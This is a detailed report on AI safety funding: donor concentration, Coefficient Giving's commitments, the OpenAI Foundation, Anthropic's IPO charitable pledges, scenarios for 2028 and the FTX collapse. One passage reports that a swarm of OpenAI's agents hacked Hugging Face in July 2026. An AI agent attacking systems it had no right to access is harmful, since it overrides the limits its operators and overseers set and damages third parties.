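In 2023, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million to AI safety, including $46 million from Open Philanthropy. The total for 2025 is seven times that amount, and the total for 2026 would be 23 times. Giving by the main funds rose by an average of about $13 million a year between 2014 and 2024, but the total should rise by nearly $1.3 billion from 2025 to 2026. Some of the growth since 2023 appears because Manifund's figures cover more funders, but more than half of it comes from Coefficient.

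Even so, AI safety gets far less than some other causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donations for reducing climate risk were $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Manifund's $566 million for 2025, since Coefficient's commitments more than doubled between the two years. Coefficient probably counted more funders or used a broader definition than Manifund. If Manifund's forecast for 2026 is right, the 2023 climate figure is only five to eight times AI safety funding in 2026.

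### How concentrated is the money?

Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the $566 million in AI safety funding in 2025, or 72%, and $1 billion of the $1.85 billion in 2026, or 54%. Economists measure concentration across a whole market by squaring each participant's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. For AI safety, that number is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, even though Manifund lists 13 funders.

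Coefficient's share for 2025 is lower than the over 80% that Moore estimated for all global catastrophic risks. One reason is that Manifund includes Macroscopic, which Moore's survey left out. Manifund also leaves out some smaller funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in six months. Adding the institute's grants would lower Coefficient's 2025 share by only one percentage point. Astralis distributed over $30 million in its first 18 months, and if all of that fell in 2025, including it would lower Coefficient's share to 69%.

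Whether Coefficient's share falls to 54% in 2026 depends mostly on four funders: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Funders other than Coefficient gave $157 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $852 million in 2026. The four account for $560 million of that increase, and their 2026 figures are all targets or estimates. If each gave only half its figure, Coefficient's share would be about 65%.

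Funders don't always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the fund seems never to have given the money, and its website no longer mentions it.

Double counting affects the total less, at least where the amounts are public. Coefficient supports BlueDot, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing that $2 million and everything BlueDot and Manifund expect to give would lower the 2026 total by $21 million, or about 1%.

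The overlap could be larger among wealthy donors who use more than one adviser, because two organisations could each take credit for the same gift. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual donors to AI safety, and it also put donors in touch with Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient's staff also influence more money than the table lists under Coefficient, because some of their clients' gifts must appear under other funders or not at all.

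### What Coefficient's $1 billion covers

Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for all catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from earlier in the year, also gives around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. If $150 million of that went to biosecurity, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding would be 50% instead of 54%.

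In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work. Separately, it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

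The 2025 figure is uncertain. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, and it isn't clear whether that includes policy. Its AI policy team directed over $140 million that year. Coefficient's share of all funding in 2025 was 69% if the $351 million includes policy, and 76% if it doesn't.

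Funders also commit money before researchers spend it. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users. They recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. If the two organisations spend the money evenly, about $80 million will fund work after the first year. The total for 2026 is therefore a better guide to funders' decisions than to researchers' spending that year.

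Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than all the other listed funders combined gave in 2025. Manifund has made grants as small as $12,000. Coefficient has also paid for tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, for policy research at think tanks, and for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications.

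Coefficient also invests in companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default it donates all its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Anyone adding up AI safety funding has to decide whether to include these investments, since the same money could also count as a gift to global health.

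### Counting by donor

The table lists the organisations that make or recommend grants, but several of them draw on the same fortunes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), who leads Coefficient's AI policy team, expects about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026. Moskovitz has also agreed to pay $29.03 million of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. These sums total $1.034 billion, or 56% of the 2026 total, compared with 54% for Coefficient.

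Tallinn is paying $34.10 million in the same main round and offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Together, he and the couple supply 58% of the total. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the share to 72%. These three sources would therefore provide almost as large a share of the field's money in 2026 as Coefficient alone did in 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's growth shows why it is useful to count funding by donor as well as by grantmaker. The fund's main round recommended $63.13 million in 2026, up from $34.33 million in 2025 and well above the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. Tallinn is paying about as much as the fund gave in 2025, and practically all of the increase came from Moskovitz. A charity that won a grant from the fund to rely less on Coefficient may therefore have gained different evaluators but much less independence from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune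 than it hoped.

Each donor's share is harder to calculate for 2025, because part of Coefficient's money came from other people. Good Ventures provided about four-fifths of Coefficient's giving across all causes. If the same was true of AI safety, the couple gave about $327 million, or 58% of the field's total. If Coefficient's other donors gave only to other causes, the couple's share was 72%. The 56% estimate for 2026 likewise holds only if Good Ventures supplies the full $1 billion, as Muehlhauser expected in May.

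### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder and the hardest to assess. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion when the restructuring was completed in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit had done very little for several years before that. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business.

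The foundation plans to spend much more now. OpenAI expects it to invest at least $1 billion within a year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience (society's ability to cope with the risks of AI). Part of that money is an early instalment of a $25 billion commitment, which covers only curing diseases and AI resilience. Based on these plans, Manifund estimates that $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026, which would be less than 0.2% of the stake's value in 2025.

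The firmest figure is smaller, at more than $130 million. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was working to finalise that amount in resilience grants. The programme has four areas, and only one, the safety of AI models, is AI safety in the narrow sense. Work on engineered pandemics and cyberattacks partly overlaps with AI safety, while research on how AI affects young people mostly doesn't. If only a quarter of the $250 million went to AI safety work, Coefficient's share for 2026 would rise from 54% to 60%.

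By 1 November the foundation still hadn't published a list of its resilience grants, though it does publish other grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that share $50 million to explore uses of AI in local services, the arts and journalism. Counting those grants as AI safety funding would overstate the total.

The foundation counts approved grant agreements towards its $1 billion target, not cash paid. By late September it had approved over $750 million across all its programmes but paid out about a quarter of that. Researchers may therefore receive little of the $250 million before 2027, even if the foundation approves all of it in time.

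### Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and Beckers

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in the nine months to September 2025. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

Estimates for 2026 vary widely. The July edition of the bulletin put Longview's giving at about $350 million, which Manifund calculated by doubling the rapid first-half increase in a running total on Longview's website. By November the figure was $200 million, based on hiring material that Longview has since removed. In its last public statement, Longview said only that it expected 2026 to be substantially bigger. If the table used $350 million, Coefficient's share would be 50%.

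Macroscopic Ventures began in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In AI, it focuses on preventing misuse, on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on the welfare of AI systems. The table lists $100 million for 2026, but that is the most it plans to give across all its areas, which include animal welfare and democracy, so its AI safety giving will almost certainly be lower.

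Astralis makes most of its grants from a pooled fund called Shared Horizons. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Astralis's target for 2026 is $100 million "mobilised", which could mean raised from donors but not yet granted. It aims to grant $100 million in 2027, so some of the money in the 2026 column may not reach charities until then.

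In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who founded the fund manager BIT Capital, committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. Coefficient committed more than the full €50 million in an average week of August 2026. The GTR fund supports individuals and young organisations anywhere in the world. Earlier grantees of the foundation behind it include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Safe AI Germany.

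Beckers and Astralis could still be more important than their size suggests, because in policy work it matters who the donors are. Coefficient Giving argues that a group trying to influence European law benefits from having recognisably European donors, and a conservative American group from having conservative ones. More money from the couple would not give these groups such donors. Good Ventures also declines to fund some conservative groups that Coefficient considers promising.

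### The smaller funds

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023, and it has since made more than 150 grants. It publishes no yearly totals. The table's $40 million for 2026 comes from private communications, while the estimate in Trace, a grants database that Manifund also runs, is $25 million. The difference is large for the fund, but using the lower figure would change Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

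BlueDot makes many small grants. By 1 November it had awarded 1,276, worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. Most were project grants, which averaged about $3,000, while the 95 grants for people changing careers averaged almost $60,000. BlueDot took over Coefficient's career-change programme in September 2026, so some applicants now apply to BlueDot for money that comes partly from Coefficient.

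Funds that anyone can donate to provide very little of the money for AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which together with Manifund's platform expects to give $12 million in 2026, less than 1% of the total. Many larger donors also give through the fund and the platform, so ordinary donors' share is even smaller.

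### Government programmes

No reliable total exists for government spending on AI safety, partly because official programmes often combine it with fairness, reliability and ordinary security. Britain made the clearest large commitment, announcing £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That was more than the three main philanthropic funds gave in a year at the time. Britain also awarded £31 million in 2023 to a consortium led from Southampton that works on responsible AI more broadly.

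American research grants have been smaller. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Counting the whole programme as government funding would therefore include some of Tuna and Moskovitz's money. AI Forge, the newer American programme, has no published overall budget.

Unlike donors, governments can pass laws and sometimes get access to models before release. But they are less suited to funding some of the work that donors support. A safety group that wants to criticise a government's AI policy, or campaign for a law that ministers oppose, cannot sensibly rely on those ministers for its budget.

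Alexander Berger told Smith that governments would also be slower than philanthropy, and that the new government AI safety institutes had found it hard to keep staff. He thinks donors can train experts whom regulators later hire. Berger runs the largest private funder, so he has an interest in this argument, but his organisation has recently moved quickly. For example, 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute.

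Private funders are not always so quick. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and planned to decide over the summer. By 1 November it had announced no awards from either. A university team might have heard from a government programme just as soon.

### What AI companies spend

AI companies probably spend more on safety research than any private funder except Coefficient, but none of the available figures are recent. A rough estimate from 2023 put combined spending by DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This was the likely number of safety staff multiplied by their pay, then doubled to cover offices, computing and other costs. Safety researchers may well have used more computing power than this allows for.

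The companies have grown a lot since then. The 2023 estimate assumed that between 6% and 24% of Anthropic's 164 employees worked on safety, at a cost of $600,000 each. Anthropic now has 5,300. If a tenth of them worked on safety at the same cost per person, the company would spend about $318 million a year on it, more than Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation. This is only an illustration, because the share working on safety could have fallen as Anthropic hired sales staff and engineers, and pay has surely changed.

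Companies give much less to outside researchers. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $50 million a year. Mercor, which supplies data for training AI models, announced a $5 million research fund in September 2026. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million. The forum had distributed most of the money by the end of 2025 and seems to be winding the fund down.

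Company safety teams can do research that donors would find very hard to fund elsewhere, because they can study unreleased models and run experiments on the company's own hardware. Outside researchers often depend on the companies for this access, which no grant can guarantee.

Zaremba accepts that AI companies invest heavily in model safety, but he still wants independent institutions to evaluate their models. Berger agrees that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Even if a company's safety team is honest and skilled, outsiders can't easily tell whether its managers asked the right questions or held back an embarrassing result.

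The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how donors can make outside scrutiny possible. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, and Berger told Smith that such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI still had to agree to the investigation, but Redwood already had the expertise and didn't depend on OpenAI for its budget.

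Companies are even less likely to pay for work that would restrict their business, such as campaigns for liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches for AI systems. These measures are among Tallinn's priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and some people at AI companies may support them too. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, because nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, which these measures would affect. But if it paid for biosecurity or technical research, other donors could spend more on these campaigns.

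## How far could wealth from AI companies enlarge the pool?

Anthropic, its staff and its founders have set aside or promised shares worth about $262 billion for charitable and public purposes, at the closing price on 23 November 2026. That is roughly 130 times what effective altruists gave in 2025. Very little of this wealth has reached charities so far. By 2028, it could add between $0.4 billion and $14 billion a year to AI safety funding, depending on the share price, how many people keep their promises and what they fund. By comparison, the main AI safety funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026.

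Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50 the next day, but the shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

Anthropic's shares can reach charities through a company fund, a staff programme and a pledge by the seven founders. Much of what is known about all three comes from the S-1, the registration document the company had to file with the US securities regulator before listing.

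| | Public Benefit Fund | Staff donation programme | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 846.8 million | About 242 million pledged, plus 550 million in matches | About 1.35 billion |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Each employee | Each founder |
| What binds them | Terms that Anthropic has announced | A pledge to the company's programme | Nothing legally |
| When shares can move | No payout timetable | In stages from 19 November 2026, mostly from spring 2027 | Up to 29% of holdings by mid-May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |

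### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and gave it 5% of the company's shares as of 30 June. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company rather than a private foundation, so the minimum payout required of foundations doesn't apply. Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

Until then, control of Anthropic is the best guide to who controls the money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the directors who will make up most of the board, with a complication over one seat, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The founders also use the share to elect some directors,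 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Thezvi adds that founders and staff together can overrule the trust. The founders therefore have considerable influence over both the fund and their own pledged shares.

The board can choose to give the fund another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would mean the first extra shares could come at $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November. They would then be worth more than $40 billion.

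Anthropic has suggested that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help with AI's effects on jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving anywhere, which excludes some of the policy work that AI safety donors pay for. Technical safety research would be allowed, but Anthropic's examples don't include it. The company has put more emphasis on employment, and had already committed $200 million to research in that area. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* quotes it as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed".

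### The staff programme

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have pledged shares to charitable causes of their choice. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. A $1 million gift of stock from a longer-serving employee would therefore send $4 million to charity, and charities would receive none of that if the employee never made the gift.

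Pledging also brings influence inside the company. Staff receive special shares that have no economic value but carry votes on certain matters, and thezvi reports that each person's votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. The votes may have led some employees to pledge more.

Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees can sell only through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale. An employee who decides in June 2027 to sell shares and donate the cash might not have the money until August.

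### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's S-1 describes the founders' pledges of 80% of their equity as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

The founders' lock-up is longer than the staff's. It ends two trading days after Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results, or on 18 November 2027 if that comes first. An exception lets them transfer up to 29% of their holdings from mid-May 2027 at the latest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. At the latest price, that 29% is worth about $43 billion, more than a third of what they have pledged. They could therefore begin giving on a large scale six months after the listing.

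They also already have some cash. Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering. For all seven founders, that comes to 23.65 million shares, the same number that existing shareholders sold. At $83 a share, each founder would have received about $280 million before tax. No lock-up applies to that money, so their use of it in the next few months will be the earliest evidence of how quickly they mean to give.

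The founders can keep control of Anthropic without delaying their donations. A founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock he or she held at the listing before losing a say over the 50.1% vote.

### The $156 billion estimate

On the first day of trading, TechCrunch estimated that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could deliver about $156 billion to charity, assuming a price of $95 a share. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* lists the main parts as about $80 billion in the fund, $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matches.

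The number of shares in the fund is public. For the matches, Anthropic disclosed that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to cover pledges made before 30 September. The staff's own pledges have to be worked out from the matches, and the answer depends on how many employees get the better rate. TechCrunch's $23 billion fits if 84% of the reserved shares are for 3-to-1 matches:

- 84% of 550 million is 462 million shares, which match 154 million pledged shares at 3-to-1.
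- The other 88 million match 88 million pledged shares at 1-to-1.
- Together, staff have pledged 242 million shares, worth $23 billion at $95 each.

If every match were 3-to-1, staff would have pledged only 183 million shares, or about $17 billion. With a lower proportion of 3-to-1 matches, they would have pledged more than $23 billion.

| | Shares | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At $95 (TechCrunch) |
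|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $74 billion | $80 billion |
| Company matches | 550 million | $46 billion | $48 billion | $52 billion |
| Staff pledges | 242 million | $20 billion | $21 billion | $23 billion |
| **Total** | **1,639 million** | **$136 billion** | **$144 billion** | **$156 billion** |
| Founders' pledge, not in the estimate | 1,349 million | $112 billion | $118 billion | $128 billion |

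Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. With the founders' pledge, the total at the latest price is $262 billion.

These shares make up about 16.5% of the company, but Anthropic says roughly 20% will go to public purposes. The company's figure may include pledges staff made after September or shares they had already given away. If 20% is right, the total is worth over $300 billion at the latest price.

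Neither figure includes Anthropic shares that outside investors hold for charity. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz invested early and in 2025 moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit. The listing has therefore probably increased the resources of the couple who already provide most of the money for AI safety.

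### How many new large donors?

If half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme, about 2,650 people have pledged shares. Their pledges would average $8 million each at the latest share price, or $26 million with the company's matches. The average is probably far above the median, because early employees have much more stock. But even if a tenth of the participants had pledged nine-tenths of the shares, the rest would average almost $900,000 each before matches. On paper, the number of people able to give at least $1 million may have risen by one or two thousand.

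This is more than Fortune (2026) suggested in June, when it reported that a listing at $1 trillion could make hundreds of employees millionaires. The company listed at $1.5 trillion, and KSL now expects many of the staff to become millionaires. Former employees may also hold some of the pledged shares, which would mean more donors and a smaller average pledge.

Giving $1 million every year takes a larger pledge than giving it once. An employee who pledges $1 million over ten years gives $100,000 a year, or $400,000 with a 3-to-1 match. Even with the match, she would need to pledge $2.5 million to direct $1 million a year for a decade. Before the listing, perhaps 40 to 200 people gave between $1 million and $10 million a year to effective altruist causes. If just 500 Anthropic employees joined them, the number of donors at that level would at least triple.

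Whether they will join is uncertain, because the programme includes 2,650 employees and far fewer have known ties to effective altruism. The Financial Times counted about 60 who had pledged to give 10%, and Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, but less than 1% of Anthropic's current workforce.

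Headcounts could understate how much money these people control. If 60 pledgers had given the average amount to the programme, their pledges and matches would total about $1.6 billion. If they had given ten times the average, the total would be about $16 billion, or nearly a quarter of the programme. Ten times the average is plausible for people who joined early, since they have more shares and a better match. The company's leaders have also long had links with the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist.

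### From shares to grants

The value of the gifts depends on a single share price, Anthropic's. The fund, pledges and matches were worth $183 billion at the opening price on 19 November and lost about $39 billion in three days of trading. The price is still well above its level in March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion and Transformer put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, a third of its value at the listing.

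Anthropic's share price may fall just as donors become free to give. Up to 3 billion shares could go on sale on one day in spring 2027, about three times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering. Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted by Financial Express, was reminded of Cerebras, which listed at $185 a share in May 2026 and dropped in late September as insiders' shares came onto the market. Kramer doesn't claim that Anthropic's shares will do the same, and holders may sell fewer shares than the schedule allows.

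Tax should take little from the gifts if donors give shares directly, because American donors owe no capital gains tax on shares they give to charity. A Californian who sells first can owe up to about 37% of the gain in federal and state tax. But donors whose gifts are large relative to their income can save more tax by spreading them over decades, because they can generally deduct gifts of appreciated shares only up to 30% of their income in a given year and must use any excess within the next five years. A founder who gives away $16 billion of stock in a year when his income is $1 billion can deduct $300 million that year, and much of the rest of the deduction may expire before he can use it.

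Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which may add a further delay. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the companies that offer these accounts to Anthropic staff. He told the Associated Press that people who work in AI already see its impact and are "giving now". He may be right, but his business benefits if people believe him.

Some people will break their promises or take a very long time to keep them. The nearest precedent for the founders' pledge is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, and it isn't legally binding either. Their giving varies widely. Tuna and Moskovitz give unusually fast, while Elon Musk, who has also signed, has given away less than a thousandth of his fortune, by Forbes's estimate.

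Musk could still fulfil the pledge through his will, so nobody can say he has broken it. But a bequest decades from now would do far less for AI safety than a gift in 2028. Transformer notes that billionaires used to turn to charity long after their companies went public, often in retirement, until Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg set up their philanthropies around the time Facebook went public. Anthropic's founders have made their promise at a similar stage. If they think powerful AI is close, they have a stronger reason than earlier donors to give soon.

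Donors' choice of cause may reduce the money for AI safety more than any other factor. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the staff's money would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. Those groups also work on global health and animal welfare, and the Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, already has contacts among the staff. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Some critics expect people who own AI shares to avoid funding charities that want to slow the industry.

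Most of the company's own recent giving has gone elsewhere. Anthropic has promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and the city firefighters' toy programme. It has put $150 million into fellowships that place early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. It did give $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but the lobbying rule would presumably stop the Public Benefit Fund from making a similar gift. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

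### Nan Ransohoff's forecast

In a widely shared forecast from May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. A brief by AICV (2026), which follows AI in California's Coachella Valley, gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion, apparently from the same post. That would raise American charitable giving by 6% to 17%. In August, The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* forecast tens of billions of dollars for effective altruism in particular but gave no yearly rate.

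Anthropic's donors would have to pay out 14% of their $262 billion every year to produce $37 billion by themselves. Including the OpenAI Foundation's stake, at its 2025 value of $130 billion, lowers the necessary rate to about 9%, which is still higher than the rate at which Tuna and Moskovitz give. However, Ransohoff wrote before Anthropic's valuation rose by half, and her estimate also covers people at other companies.

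The sceptics mostly doubt that donors will spend the money quickly. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and "not an automatic step". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, said that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth. But he expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier ones because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

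Some charities are preparing anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was phones, because recipients without one have to buy it, usually for about $15 out of their first payment. GiveDirectly has raised investment to supply many more. Its president, Nick Allardice, says he is cautiously optimistic. AI safety groups will compete for the same donors with charities like GiveDirectly, which can pay out very large sums directly to recipients without first hiring researchers.

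### A low and a high case for AI safety

The two cases below estimate how much Anthropic's three channels could add to AI safety funding in 2028, the first full year after all the lock-ups end. They leave out other AI companies, any increase in the Public Benefit Fund's stake, and the shares that Tuna and Moskovitz gave away.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $43.82 (half the price on 23 November) | $111.50 (the opening price on 19 November) |
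| **Staff pledges and matches** | | |
| Pledged shares that donors actually give | 50% | 90% |
| Share of that money paid to charities in the year | 10% | 24% |
| Share of payments for AI safety | 20% | 50% |
| *AI safety money from staff* | *$0.35 billion* | *$9.5 billion* |
| **Public Benefit Fund** | | |
| Share of the fund paid out in the year | 2% | 5% |
| Share of payments for AI safety | 5% | 20% |
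| *AI safety money from the fund* | *$0.04 billion* | *$0.9 billion* |
| **Founders' pledge** | | |
| Pledged shares in charitable accounts by the start of 2028 | 10% | 50% |
| Share of that money paid to charities in the year | 5% | 10% |
| Share of payments for AI safety | 20% | 50% |
| *AI safety money from founders* | *$0.06 billion* | *$3.8 billion* |
| **Total for AI safety in 2028** | **$0.4 billion** | **$14.2 billion** |

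In the high case for staff, 792 million pledged and matching shares at $111.50 each are worth $88 billion. If donors give 90% of the shares, $79 billion reaches charitable accounts. If those accounts pay out 24% of that, all causes together receive $19 billion, half of which goes to AI safety.

The assumed payout rate of 24% is the average for donor-advised funds in 2020, and the 5% rate is the legal minimum for foundations. The high case uses 50% for staff and founders because about half of Coefficient Giving's money went to global catastrophic risks in 2025. The shares for AI safety in the low case, and all the figures for how many promises people keep, are guesses.

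The low case would add about a quarter to the $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, and the high case would add nearly eight times that amount. Neither is likely, because each requires every assumption to fall at the same end of its range. For instance, a high share price could easily coincide with slow giving, since donors who expect the price to keep rising have a reason to wait.

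In the high case, the three channels would pay out about $31 billion for all causes, somewhat less than Ransohoff's lower figure for the whole industry. That pace couldn't last long without further gains in the share price, because paying out 24% a year would halve the staff's accounts in about two and a half years. Some of the money may also replace existing gifts or be counted in existing totals, because Anthropic employees could already be among the unnamed donors who give through Longview and Astralis.

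The staff provide most of the new AI safety money, 78% in the low case and 67% in the high case, although their pledges and matches are worth less than either the fund or the founders' pledge. They can give sooner than the founders and are freer than the fund to choose AI safety. If the staff in the high case paid out only 10% a year rather than 24%, the total would fall from $14.2 billion to $8.7 billion. If the founders instead gave nothing by 2028, the total would be $10.5 billion.

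## What does reliance on a few donors do to AI safety organisations?

An AI safety organisation with one dominant donor can lose most of its budget if that donor goes bankrupt, loses money on the stock market or changes their mind. It may also avoid research or campaigns that the donor dislikes. In return, it spends little time raising money and can get large grants quickly from people who know the field. The most severe loss so far came when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

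### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund, part of the FTX exchange's charitable foundation, launched in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In about four months it made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. At that rate the fund would have put $60 million a year into AI, more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

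*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure, a New York Times estimate that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. About $500 million of that was a stake in Anthropic that the bankruptcy estate later sold at a profit. The remaining $30 million or so is consistent with the Future Fund's own figures.

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Some university researchers never received the money they had been promised. Others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

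Recipients had reason to worry about money they had already spent. Under US bankruptcy law, the managers of a bankrupt company's estate can recover money the company gave away in the two years before it filed. They must show that the company meant to defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A donor gets nothing of similar value for a gift, so a charity may have to repay it even if the charity acted honestly. Congress has protected some gifts by individuals, but not gifts by companies.

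FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and went after the largest first, according to the *FTX Examiner Report*. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing. They decided the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people who had received less than $50,000 also got letters demanding repayment.

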